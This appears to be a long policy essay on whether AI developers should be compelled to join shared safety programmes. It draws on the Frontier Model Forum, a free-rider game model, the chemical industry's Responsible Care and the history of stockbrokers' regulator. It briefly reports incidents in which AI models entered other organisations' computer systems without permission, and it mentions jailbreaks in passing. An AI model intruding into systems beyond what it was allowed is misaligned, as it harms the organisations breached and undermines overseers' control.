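# Compulsory participation in shared safety programmes among AI developers

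## What a shared safety programme is, and when joining it is compulsory

In a shared safety programme, competing firms pool tests, incident reports, inspectors, research money or liability to reduce a common risk. Stockbrokers and nuclear operators have run such programmes for decades, and stockbrokers in the United States must join one. The companies that build the most capable AI models began setting up their own in 2023. Membership has so far been voluntary, but some lawmakers and scholars now want to make it compulsory.

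Suppose four AI companies set up a common body that tests how much every new model would help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Each company pays a share of the cost and agrees to hold back any model that fails. A fifth company, about as advanced as the others, stays out. It can release its models sooner because it doesn't wait for the tests, but if one of them caused a disaster, the public would probably be angry at all five companies. The government considers requiring the fifth company to join. Would the company fight the requirement, or join and then cooperate as little as it could? Would the cost fall evenly on the five companies, or mostly on the smallest?

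Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will have a chance to write binding rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) warns that this will be difficult, partly because President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

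The fifth company in the example is a hold-out, meaning a firm outside a programme that its competitors have joined. The term applies whether the firm objects to the programme, never got round to applying, or applied and the members refused to admit it.

### What the firms pool

Tests are the easiest thing to share. Experts write one set of questions, every developer runs its models on them, and outsiders can compare the results. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety association, records that the test received support from a fund that AI companies and philanthropists pay into. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all obtain the questions, so a company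 that never paid into the fund can presumably use them too.

Firms can also pool incident reports. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. If one company discovers a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), it can warn the others before attackers try it on their models.

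Pooled inspectors check several competing firms instead of working for one. Three members of Congress have published a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The most familiar kind of shared safety programme is research funding. The $12 million AI Safety Fund, which also supported the virology test, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

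The most extensive kind of shared safety programme is pooled liability, in which all members pay towards the damage that one of them causes. If one developer's model carried out a ruinous cyberattack, its competitors would help to compensate the victims. AI developers have no arrangement of this kind. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls the idea shared residual liability and is sceptical of it. He expects that firms would bargain over safety rules one-on-one and in private, and that they would need complicated insurance arrangements to stop members from growing careless with each other's money.

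These arrangements place very different demands on a firm. Running a common test takes some staff time. Reporting an incident shows competitors where a firm's product is weak, and an inspector who moves between companies may carry knowledge from one to another. A firm in a liability pool risks its own money on the conduct of rivals it does not control. Companies are unlikely to resist all of these equally, so a finding about one form of pooling should not be assumed to apply to the others.

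### Two distinctions

Arguments about AI regulation often conflate whether a safety programme is compulsory with whether it is shared. A programme is voluntary if a firm can stay out and keep doing business on ordinary terms, and compulsory otherwise. It is shared if a firm meets its duty together with its competitors, and individual if the firm does so alone.

A legal duty to publish one's own safety plan is compulsory but individual. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that contains such a duty. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Each developer could do all of this without communicating or exchanging money with any other developer.

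The Frontier Model Forum is the reverse case. Its members share information and research money, and no law obliges anyone to belong.

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is neither shared nor compulsory. Each signatory agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Elon Musk's xAI signed, although Thomas names it as the only major American developer outside the Forum. Some firms may find an individual promise easier to accept than a common programme, but one company's choices are weak evidence for that.

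| | Individual | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | The 2026 White House accord: each signatory hires its own auditor | The Frontier Model Forum |
| **Compulsory** | Anthropic's draft bill: each large developer publishes its own safety plan | For stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA); for American AI developers, only proposals |

Some duties are hard to classify as individual or shared. Reporting incidents to the Department of Commerce is an individual duty if the department keeps the reports to itself. It becomes a shared one if officials remove the company's name and pass the lesson on to every other developer, whatever the statute calls the arrangement. Similarly, outside auditing is an individual duty if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, but a shared one if a common staff of auditors is paid from a common budget.

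Much of what people say about how firms react to regulation comes from compulsory individual duties, such as disclosure laws, with which companies have plenty of experience. A compulsory shared programme also makes a firm depend on its competitors and contribute to resources that they also use. Voluntary forums provide evidence about shared programmes, but only from firms that wanted to be members.

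### Degrees of compulsion

Compulsion comes in degrees, and what sets them apart is the consequence of staying out.

The mildest is an open invitation. A firm that declines loses the programme's services and perhaps some reputation, and nothing else happens to it.

A scheme can also reward developers for joining. A California bill, SB 813, would set up a commission to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A developer that submitted to the check could gain some protection in lawsuits. Thomas considers the scheme voluntary and argues that it therefore cannot end the competition that leads developers to spend too little on safety.

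In the third degree, a firm that stays out loses insurance or customers. This can happen without a law. Cyber insurers, for example, have in recent years got clients to take basic precautions, such as timely software updates, by writing them into their policies, though Thomas notes that this came after decades of failure. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover an AI developer that had not joined a testing programme, and a large corporate customer or a government department could refuse to buy from it.

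The fourth degree is a legal bar on operating. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the plainest version, a framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every AI company would need a public charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority, funded by charter fees, would handle the smaller ones and manage federal testing. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill, and it does not define an AI company.

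Participation counts as compulsory here from the third degree upwards, where a firm can no longer stay out and do business on ordinary terms. The boundary with the second degree is not sharp. Protection from lawsuits is a bonus when one developer in five has it, but once four in five have it, investors and insurers may come to treat it as normal, which leaves the fifth at a disadvantage that no legislator imposed. Market pressure can also be stronger than a legal penalty. A company with billions in revenue can easily absorb a small fine for non-membership, but losing its insurance may be much harder to bear.

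### Who would have to join

These programmes concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Thomas estimates that a compulsory American body would have perhaps a dozen members. The Forum has six members, and xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, which both signed the White House accord, bring the number of firms to eight. With so few firms, one hold-out may be responsible for a large part of the risk that the programme exists to reduce, whereas it would hardly matter in an industry of several thousand.

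Each proposal sets its own coverage threshold, above which a firm must take part. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover a company that trains very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Companies that train advanced models still differ greatly in size. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models compete with American ones, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. OpenAI planned to run a single project, an automated research assistant, on about eight times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software) as DeepSeek has in total. The full gap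 between the two companies must be wider, since OpenAI also uses its machines for other work. An American membership law might not reach DeepSeek, but the figures show that a company can be well known for its models and still have a small fraction of the leader's resources. A flat fee or fixed testing requirement would be a much heavier burden for such a company than for the leader.

### The Frontier Model Forum

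The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI developers have to a standing shared programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies, and its *Publications* page, which lists news and papers up to the end of July 2026, records no later additions.

The Forum identifies good practice, supports research and helps members exchange information. It convenes working groups on biological risk, manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, and publishes papers on subjects such as AI agent security and incident reporting. Its board has one executive from each member company.

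An applicant to the Forum must show that it can build or deploy frontier models. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks of those models, publish guidelines for managing them, and have an internal review process that could delay or suspend a release. The Forum can therefore turn away a developer with a poor safety record. A compulsory programme would have to include that developer, whose participation would matter most.

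Members also promise to help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The equivalent in a compulsory programme is an assessment, or levy, which members must pay. The Forum's operating revenue was only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. If the six members had paid all of it in equal shares, each would have contributed $500,000, or 0.05% of Anthropic's proposed threshold for research spending.

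The Forum has no means of enforcement. Its annual report describes research grants, papers and meetings, but no inspections, fines or power to stop a release. Each member runs its own review process and decides whether to delay a model.

### What a self-regulatory organisation is

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants Congress to turn the Forum into a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is a body that an industry runs and funds to write and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government agency. American finance has worked this way since 1934. The SRO drafts the rules, because its people know the business, and the agency can approve, change or reject them. The SRO's staff examine member firms and can fine them, suspend them or permanently expel them from the trade. A firm can appeal a penalty to the agency and then to the courts. Every American brokerage firm must join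 an SRO called FINRA.

Thomas says the Forum would need statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight to become such a body. It could have some of these without the others. The SRO that the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident has no government supervisor, and Congress could in principle give the Forum a supervisor without forcing xAI to join. "Self-regulation" can therefore mean a club that polices itself or a body backed by federal law, and a company that endorses self-regulation may have either in mind.

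### Resistance and distribution

The fifth company in the opening example raises two questions that need different evidence. One is whether firms resist compulsion. A firm may lobby against the law, sue over it, or join and hand over as little as the rules allow. Compulsion may also make firms that would have cooperated voluntarily less willing to cooperate. Evidence on this question comes from what firms did in court, in legislatures, and after joining.

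Distribution covers who pays the assessments, who bears the compliance cost (what a firm spends internally to meet the rules), and who benefits from a safer industry, a better reputation or a weaker competitor. Account books and market shares are better evidence of this than speeches.

A company's willingness to join a programme doesn't depend only on what joining would cost. A company may oppose a programme that would leave it better off, because it distrusts the people who would see its test results. A large company may welcome one that costs it millions, if the same rules would take up a larger share of a smaller rival's budget. Thomas argues that compliance costs are no real barrier to entry in this industry, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. That may well be true for the leading companies, but it is less obviously true for a developer that has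 just crossed a $500 million revenue threshold. Companies that can easily afford to join may also still resist.

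## What happens when joining is voluntary

A safety programme can benefit a whole industry and still leave each firm that joins worse off than if it had stayed out. Each member does its own safety work, but the benefit goes to all its competitors, including non-members. A firm that benefits without contributing is free riding. Economists have built simple game-theory models to work out how many participants a voluntary arrangement can keep. They developed these models for environmental treaties, but the reasoning applies equally well to companies.

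### The participation game

Suppose an industry has N firms. Each firm that joins the programme pays a cost c, which covers staff, fees and the sales it loses while it waits for test results. Its safety work is worth b to every firm, since an accident at any one of them would hurt them all. With k members, an outsider gets kb and a member gets kb − c.

The game assumes that b is smaller than c, so a firm that joins alone loses money. It also assumes that c is smaller than Nb, so one firm's effort is worth more to the industry as a whole than it costs.

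In an example with ten firms, each member contributes c = 1, and each contribution gives every member b = 0.3. If three firms joined, each would get 0.9 and contribute 1, so they would do better to drop the programme. If four joined, each would get 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. A coalition is stable at the smallest number of members k for which kb is at least c, which here is four.

If one of the four firms left, the other three would lose 0.1 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the firm that left would get nothing. Each member therefore stays and keeps its 0.2. A fifth firm has no reason to join, because it already gets 1.2 without joining and would net only 0.5 as a member. A coalition of five would shrink to four, because any member would gain by leaving, knowing that the other four would carry on.

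| | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | All ten firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | – | 0 | 0 |
| Four join voluntarily | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| All ten must join | 2.0 | – | 20 |

The game does not determine which four firms join. All ten would rather be among the six outsiders, so each has a reason to wait for others to join first.

In this example compulsion makes every firm better off, even the free riders, who go from 1.2 to 2.0, so they should all welcome a law that makes everyone join. That result depends on the numbers. If b is only 0.15, it takes seven members to make the programme worthwhile, and each of them nets 0.05, while the three hold-outs get 1.05 each. Under compulsion each of the ten firms would net 0.5. The industry's total would rise from 3.5 to 5, but the three hold-outs would each lose 0.55, so they would have a sound commercial reason to fight the law.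 In general, a hold-out gains from compulsion only if Nb − c is greater than the kb it already gets for free.

All this assumes that the coalition collapses if one member leaves. Without that assumption, a firm that left the group of four would still get 0.9 from the remaining three, which beats the 0.2 it had as a member. The other members can reason the same way, and in the end nobody joins. The coalition therefore depends on a threat to stop the programme if anyone leaves, which is hard to believe when the programme is about safety. If one of four AI companies that test their models for help with biological weapons quit, the other three would probably keep testing, because their employees, customers and lawyers would object if they stopped. A company that expects this can leave and still benefit from the others' tests.

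Other changes to the game make cooperation easier. Members may get benefits that outsiders do not, such as a better reputation or early warning of attacks. If these were worth 0.8 to each member, the net cost of joining would fall to 0.2, which is less than b, and all ten firms would join without any law. Firms that deal with each other for years can also reward cooperation and punish free-riding. In laboratory experiments with such games, people often cooperate more than the simple theory predicts. The ten firms in the example are identical, but a very large developer may gain enough from a safer industry to pay for the programme alone.

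### How much risk one hold-out adds

In the game, a player who stays out only fails to contribute. A real company that stays out may also be more dangerous than the firms in the programme, and a serious accident at one company can harm people who have never dealt with any of these companies.

Suppose ten developers all belong to a programme and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one accident. If one firm stays out and has a 5% chance of causing an accident, the overall chance rises to 13.2%. If that firm's chance is 20%, the overall chance rises to 26.9%.

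The nine members can do little about this by reducing their own risk further. If each of them halved its risk to 0.5%, the total would fall from 26.9% to 23.5%. Bringing the hold-out's risk down to 1% would cut the total to 9.6%. The members could therefore spend heavily on further precautions and still reduce the total by less than if they got the last firm to join.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats accidents at different firms as independent. They may not be, since developers use similar methods and could share the same flaw. Even a careful company might stay out because it considers the common standard too weak. The most important assumption is that joining would bring a dangerous firm's risk down to the level of the others, and the chemical industry provides evidence on this.

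### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared that the public and legislators would blame the whole industry. Canadian manufacturers set up the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association required its members to take part, but companies did not have to join the association. In the programme's early years, companies assessed their own progress.

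King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme. They covered about 3,600 American plants owned by some 1,500 firms between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Using the reports on toxic releases that plants must file with the government, they compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

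The first finding is an example of adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract the wrong firms. A respected label is most useful to a company with a bad reputation, and if nobody checks, the company can get the label without doing the work. The second finding is harder to interpret because the firms that joined differed from those that didn't, and they might have improved slowly whether or not they joined.

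In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

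The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which covers the same years, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary code may help a firm do what already serves its interests but achieve little where the damage falls on others. Catastrophic misuse of an AI model partly resembles both cases, because it could ruin the developer but most of the victims would be strangers.

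The American association later made outside certification a condition of membership, so independent auditors now check each company's management systems. The data in these studies end before that change. They are evidence about a programme in which firms assessed themselves, and a poor guide to one with independent auditors.

### What AI companies did with their promises to the White House

AI companies made their first large set of voluntary promises in July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

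*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" used public disclosures to score 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary AI commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

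A low score may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a firm has good reasons not to describe how it guards valuable model weights. Some commitments also suited some companies poorly, since several signatories did little model development of their own and had few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score shows that a company did something, but the company might have done it without the commitment.

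The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's entry requirements include published safety guidelines, and a company that has published them would do well on a test of published evidence whether or not it joined. Those requirements probably protect the Forum from the adverse selection seen in Responsible Care, where firms with worse records tended to join.

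Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be precise, directed at the companies they suit, and publicly verifiable. The 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring compliance, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing had kept its word.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act and can expect more questions from regulators. The code therefore belongs with the schemes that reward firms for joining.

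The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

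xAI's choice shows how much depends on what a programme includes. If the code had been a single document, the company might well have rejected all of it, and its safety promises would have been lost to a dispute about copyright. A shared programme with a narrow purpose gives a reluctant firm fewer reasons to stay out.

### Early access to new models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to create a secret set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to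 other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

An earlier draft had provided for 90 days. Industry sources in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) said that many companies wanted a shorter review because the technology moves so fast. The White House had invited executives to a signing ceremony in May, then called it off at the last moment. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the cancellation followed an overnight pressure campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

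The draft that they opposed was voluntary too, and it contained the same ban on compulsory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. Opponents may have expected the voluntary programme to become compulsory. If so, a government can't avoid resistance to compulsion simply by calling a programme voluntary.

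OpenAI and Microsoft praised the final order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its deadline in early August. The official who confirmed this to the press gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Because the tests are secret and the framework is undisclosed, the public is unlikely to learn which developers take part or to notice when one stops. That weakens the embarrassment that voluntary schemes usually rely on as a penalty.

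The order offers developers that take part a say in which organisations receive their models early. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, notes that the order contains no criteria for selecting these organisations. Officials therefore have considerable freedom to help or frustrate a developer's plans, which may make some firms keener to take part and others more wary.

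### The White House Accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 is broader. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

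The accord's only shared commitment is to meet regularly and develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. National Law Review adds that the accord does not define an independent auditor or require the audit results to be published. Each company can also decide how much to show the auditor it hires.

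Administration officials and the companies met on 3 December 2026 and set the first deadlines. Besides hiring their auditors, the companies agreed to form the internal teams by 31 December and to announce by then how they would set up controls against models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have the board committees meet. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting gave the accord more weight.

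The deadlines correct part of what went wrong in 2023, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The outsider still wouldn't know what the auditor found, and since each company writes its own minimum standards, a company could meet every deadline with very weak ones.

The accord also has its hold-outs, though the coverage usually lists only those who signed. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are not among the six signatories. The table compares these two companies and the six signatories across the four main arrangements:

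| | White House commitments, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | EU code (list of August 2025) | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | One chapter | Yes |

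Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined all four arrangements, and the same three are planning their own standards body. No arrangement has all eight companies as full participants. The participation game predicts this partial coverage, but it does not explain why Meta joined the Forum but refused the European code. Companies evidently care about a programme's terms and who runs it, as well as the burden of joining.

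Any list of signatories can also become outdated as new developers emerge. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that the accord would not bind a new frontier developer that chose not to sign. Smaller companies also had no say in drafting a standard that courts may later treat as normal practice for the whole industry.

### What voluntary schemes do well

Voluntary schemes are quick to set up. The first seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, while the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. The framework for early access took two months from order to completion. If new models bring new dangers every few months, a weak agreement now may prevent more harm than a strong law in three years, provided the agreement doesn't delay the law.

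Voluntary commitments are also easy to change. The White House rewrote the scope of its 2023 commitments within two months, when it brought in a second group of companies. The first version covered models more powerful than anything then on the market, which would have left out most of what the new signatories made. The revised version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The same change to a statute would have required an amendment. The National Law Review argues for letting companies and independent evaluators work out the details of technical safeguards, because a law that prescribes particular ones can quickly become obsolete. But a company can weaken a voluntary promise as fast as it can improve one.

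Candour may be the most valuable advantage of voluntary participation. A company that fears a fine or a lawsuit will let its lawyers decide what it reveals. Wang and colleagues recognise that voluntary measures let firms pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. These reports are encouraging, but the victim of a break-in may reveal it anyway. A better test of candour would be whether companies report failures that no outsider could discover, and nobody knows how many of these go unreported.

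Enforcement can undermine this advantage even in a voluntary scheme. The Cato Institute considers it a strength of the accord that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, might punish companies that break their public promises. The threat of punishment would give companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less and in vaguer terms. A compulsory programme faces the same tension, though its designers can address it openly, for example by barring the use of incident reports in lawsuits.

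Customers may also demand safety without any scheme. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model. In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot makes each agency cheaper to run, but it sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

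In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency then decides how much to spend on additional safety training for its own version, and finally the agencies compete for customers. More training leads to fewer mistakes, though each further improvement costs more than the last.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each tries to make its chatbot safer than the others. This contradicts the common belief that competition always makes firms skimp on safety.

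The provider's safety training benefits every agency, but the provider has to bargain for its payment and recovers only part of the value it creates, so it may spend too little on that training. In this model, the provider represents the frontier developer, the company that a shared safety programme would have to include.

The result also applies only to ordinary errors, such as offensive language and unqualified advice, because Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. An agency that loses money because of a bad chatbot will demand a better one, but a hospital that suffers a cyberattack by an AI model may never have been a customer of the company that built it. The hospital would then have no contract to cancel or price to negotiate. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the kind of harm that shared safety programmes are mainly meant to prevent.

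In the model, a legal minimum level of safety raises spending, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms that buy from it. But a very strict minimum cuts profits and could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

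## Ways in which firms have been made to join

American stockbrokers, nuclear utilities and electricity companies all set up schemes to police themselves, and in each industry firms eventually had little choice but to join. Congress made it illegal for most brokers to trade without belonging to one. Nuclear utilities joined under pressure from their insurer and other utilities. Electricity companies had followed voluntary standards for decades before Congress made such standards legally binding.

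### Stockbrokers: membership by law

In the 1930s dealers traded many American securities "over the counter", which meant directly with one another and with the public instead of on an exchange. The crash of 1929 had badly damaged these dealers' reputation. In 1934 they adopted a code of fair practice that had legal force under one of President Roosevelt's recovery laws, but the Supreme Court struck down the law the next year. McGowan (1974), in *The NASD*, reports that 90% of registered dealers approved of keeping the code. But only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers joined the voluntary body that was supposed to run it, according to the *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

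Congress responded with the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed associations of dealers to register with the SEC, write rules and punish members who broke them. Congress had considered leaving the whole job to the SEC, but expected this to require many more officials and branch offices, and much more public money. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939. It had to admit almost any dealer who applied, because Congress did not want another exclusive club like the stock exchanges.

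The Act did not oblige anyone to join, but NASD members gave one another discounts that they could not give to outsiders. Non-members had to pay the public price for securities, which left little profit in reselling them, and could not take part when members brought a new issue to market. The SEC's 1963 study of the markets, which McGowan summarises, found that most brokers had to belong to survive. Most firms therefore had to join in practice long before any statute required it.

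A significant number of firms still operated without joining the NASD, and in 1964 Congress considered requiring every over-the-counter dealer to join. Sellers of mutual funds objected that their competitors would be regulating them. Insurance companies' brokerage arms feared an association run by Wall Street firms that did not understand their business. Congress instead let each firm choose between joining the NASD and accepting direct supervision by the SEC, an option that became known as SECO, short for "SEC Only". A SECO firm's staff still had to pass similar examinations, and the firm paid the SEC an annual fee.

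The number of SECO firms fell from 455 in 1969 to 276 in 1973, but had risen to about 600 when the programme ended. In March 1983 the SEC's chairman, Shad (1983), told the Senate that only 12% of eligible firms used the option and asked Congress to abolish it. The option was costly, he said, because the SEC had to duplicate the NASD's work for this small group and would have needed still more staff to hold both groups to the same standard. He gave even more weight to his view that an industry body regulates better than a government agency in many areas, such as setting and maintaining ethical standards. He also thought the old fears no longer applied, because the NASD had since admitted most of the insurance companies that once distrusted it.

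Shad's agency wanted to stop overseeing SECO firms, and he offered no figures showing that these firms treated their customers worse. The cost problem, at least, would arise in any shared programme that let firms opt out, because the government would have to maintain a full set of rules, inspectors and examinations however few firms did so.

The NASD eased the transition by waiving its joining fee and most of its entrance examinations for firms that moved early. The largest SECO firms agreed to move, which cut the number of people under direct SEC supervision from about 18,000 to 3,000. Three months after Shad's testimony, Congress passed *Public Law 98-38* (1983), which barred brokers from trading most securities unless they belonged to a registered association. The ban took effect after six months, and the law let the SEC grant exemptions. The law also exempted brokers that trade only on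 exchanges to which they belong, an exception that Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner, describes as still available on certain conditions. The SEC (1983) called the legislation a joint effort with the NASD.

By the time the law required membership, nearly nine in ten firms had already joined, and the rest were paying similar fees and following much the same rules. We can therefore learn little from this about what would happen if a government compelled firms that had never accepted any common supervision.

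### FINRA today

The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Both firms and members of the public have seats on its board. The SEC supervises FINRA's rules, budget and pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks how well the SEC does this.

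FINRA plans to spend $1.22 billion on operations in 2026 (*2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026). About two-thirds of its revenue comes from fees that depend on a firm's gross revenue, its trading volume and the number of registered people it employs. Another quarter comes from charges for particular services, such as examinations. The annual minimum is $1,200, according to *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (Barnes, 2026). If members split the operating budget equally, each would owe about $380,000, far more than many small brokerages could pay.

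FINRA's income rises with the stock market because of how its fees are calculated. It collected more than it needed in 2024 and 2025 and returned $150 million to members. A regulator funded by its members might also be tempted to raise money by fining them. FINRA's budget therefore assumes no income from fines, and the board must separately approve any use of fine money. FINRA submits proposed new or higher fees to the SEC, which publishes them for comment.

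In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. In 1973 the NASD, with a membership only slightly larger than FINRA's, barred 183 people but expelled 61 firms. Some of the people and firms FINRA has punished have challenged its powers in court.

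Brokers may behave better than they did in 1973, or FINRA may be more lenient. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) quotes a defence lawyer, Brian Rubin, who attributes the recent fall in cases partly to a strong stock market and partly to FINRA's preference for settling problems informally. Fines in 2025 totalled about $76 million, of which $26 million was a single penalty against Robinhood Securities. Counts of punishments are a poor measure of safety in any industry, because an effective inspector and a lazy one can both report few.

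### What the brokers' regulator missed

The NASD's failures are better documented than its successes. An early one began in 1939, when an Indiana power company sold $30 million of bonds through several hundred dealers, who agreed not to resell them below the offering price. When the bonds sold slowly, some dealers cut their prices, and the NASD punished them. The SEC set the penalties aside because the Maloney Act forbids the association to fix prices.

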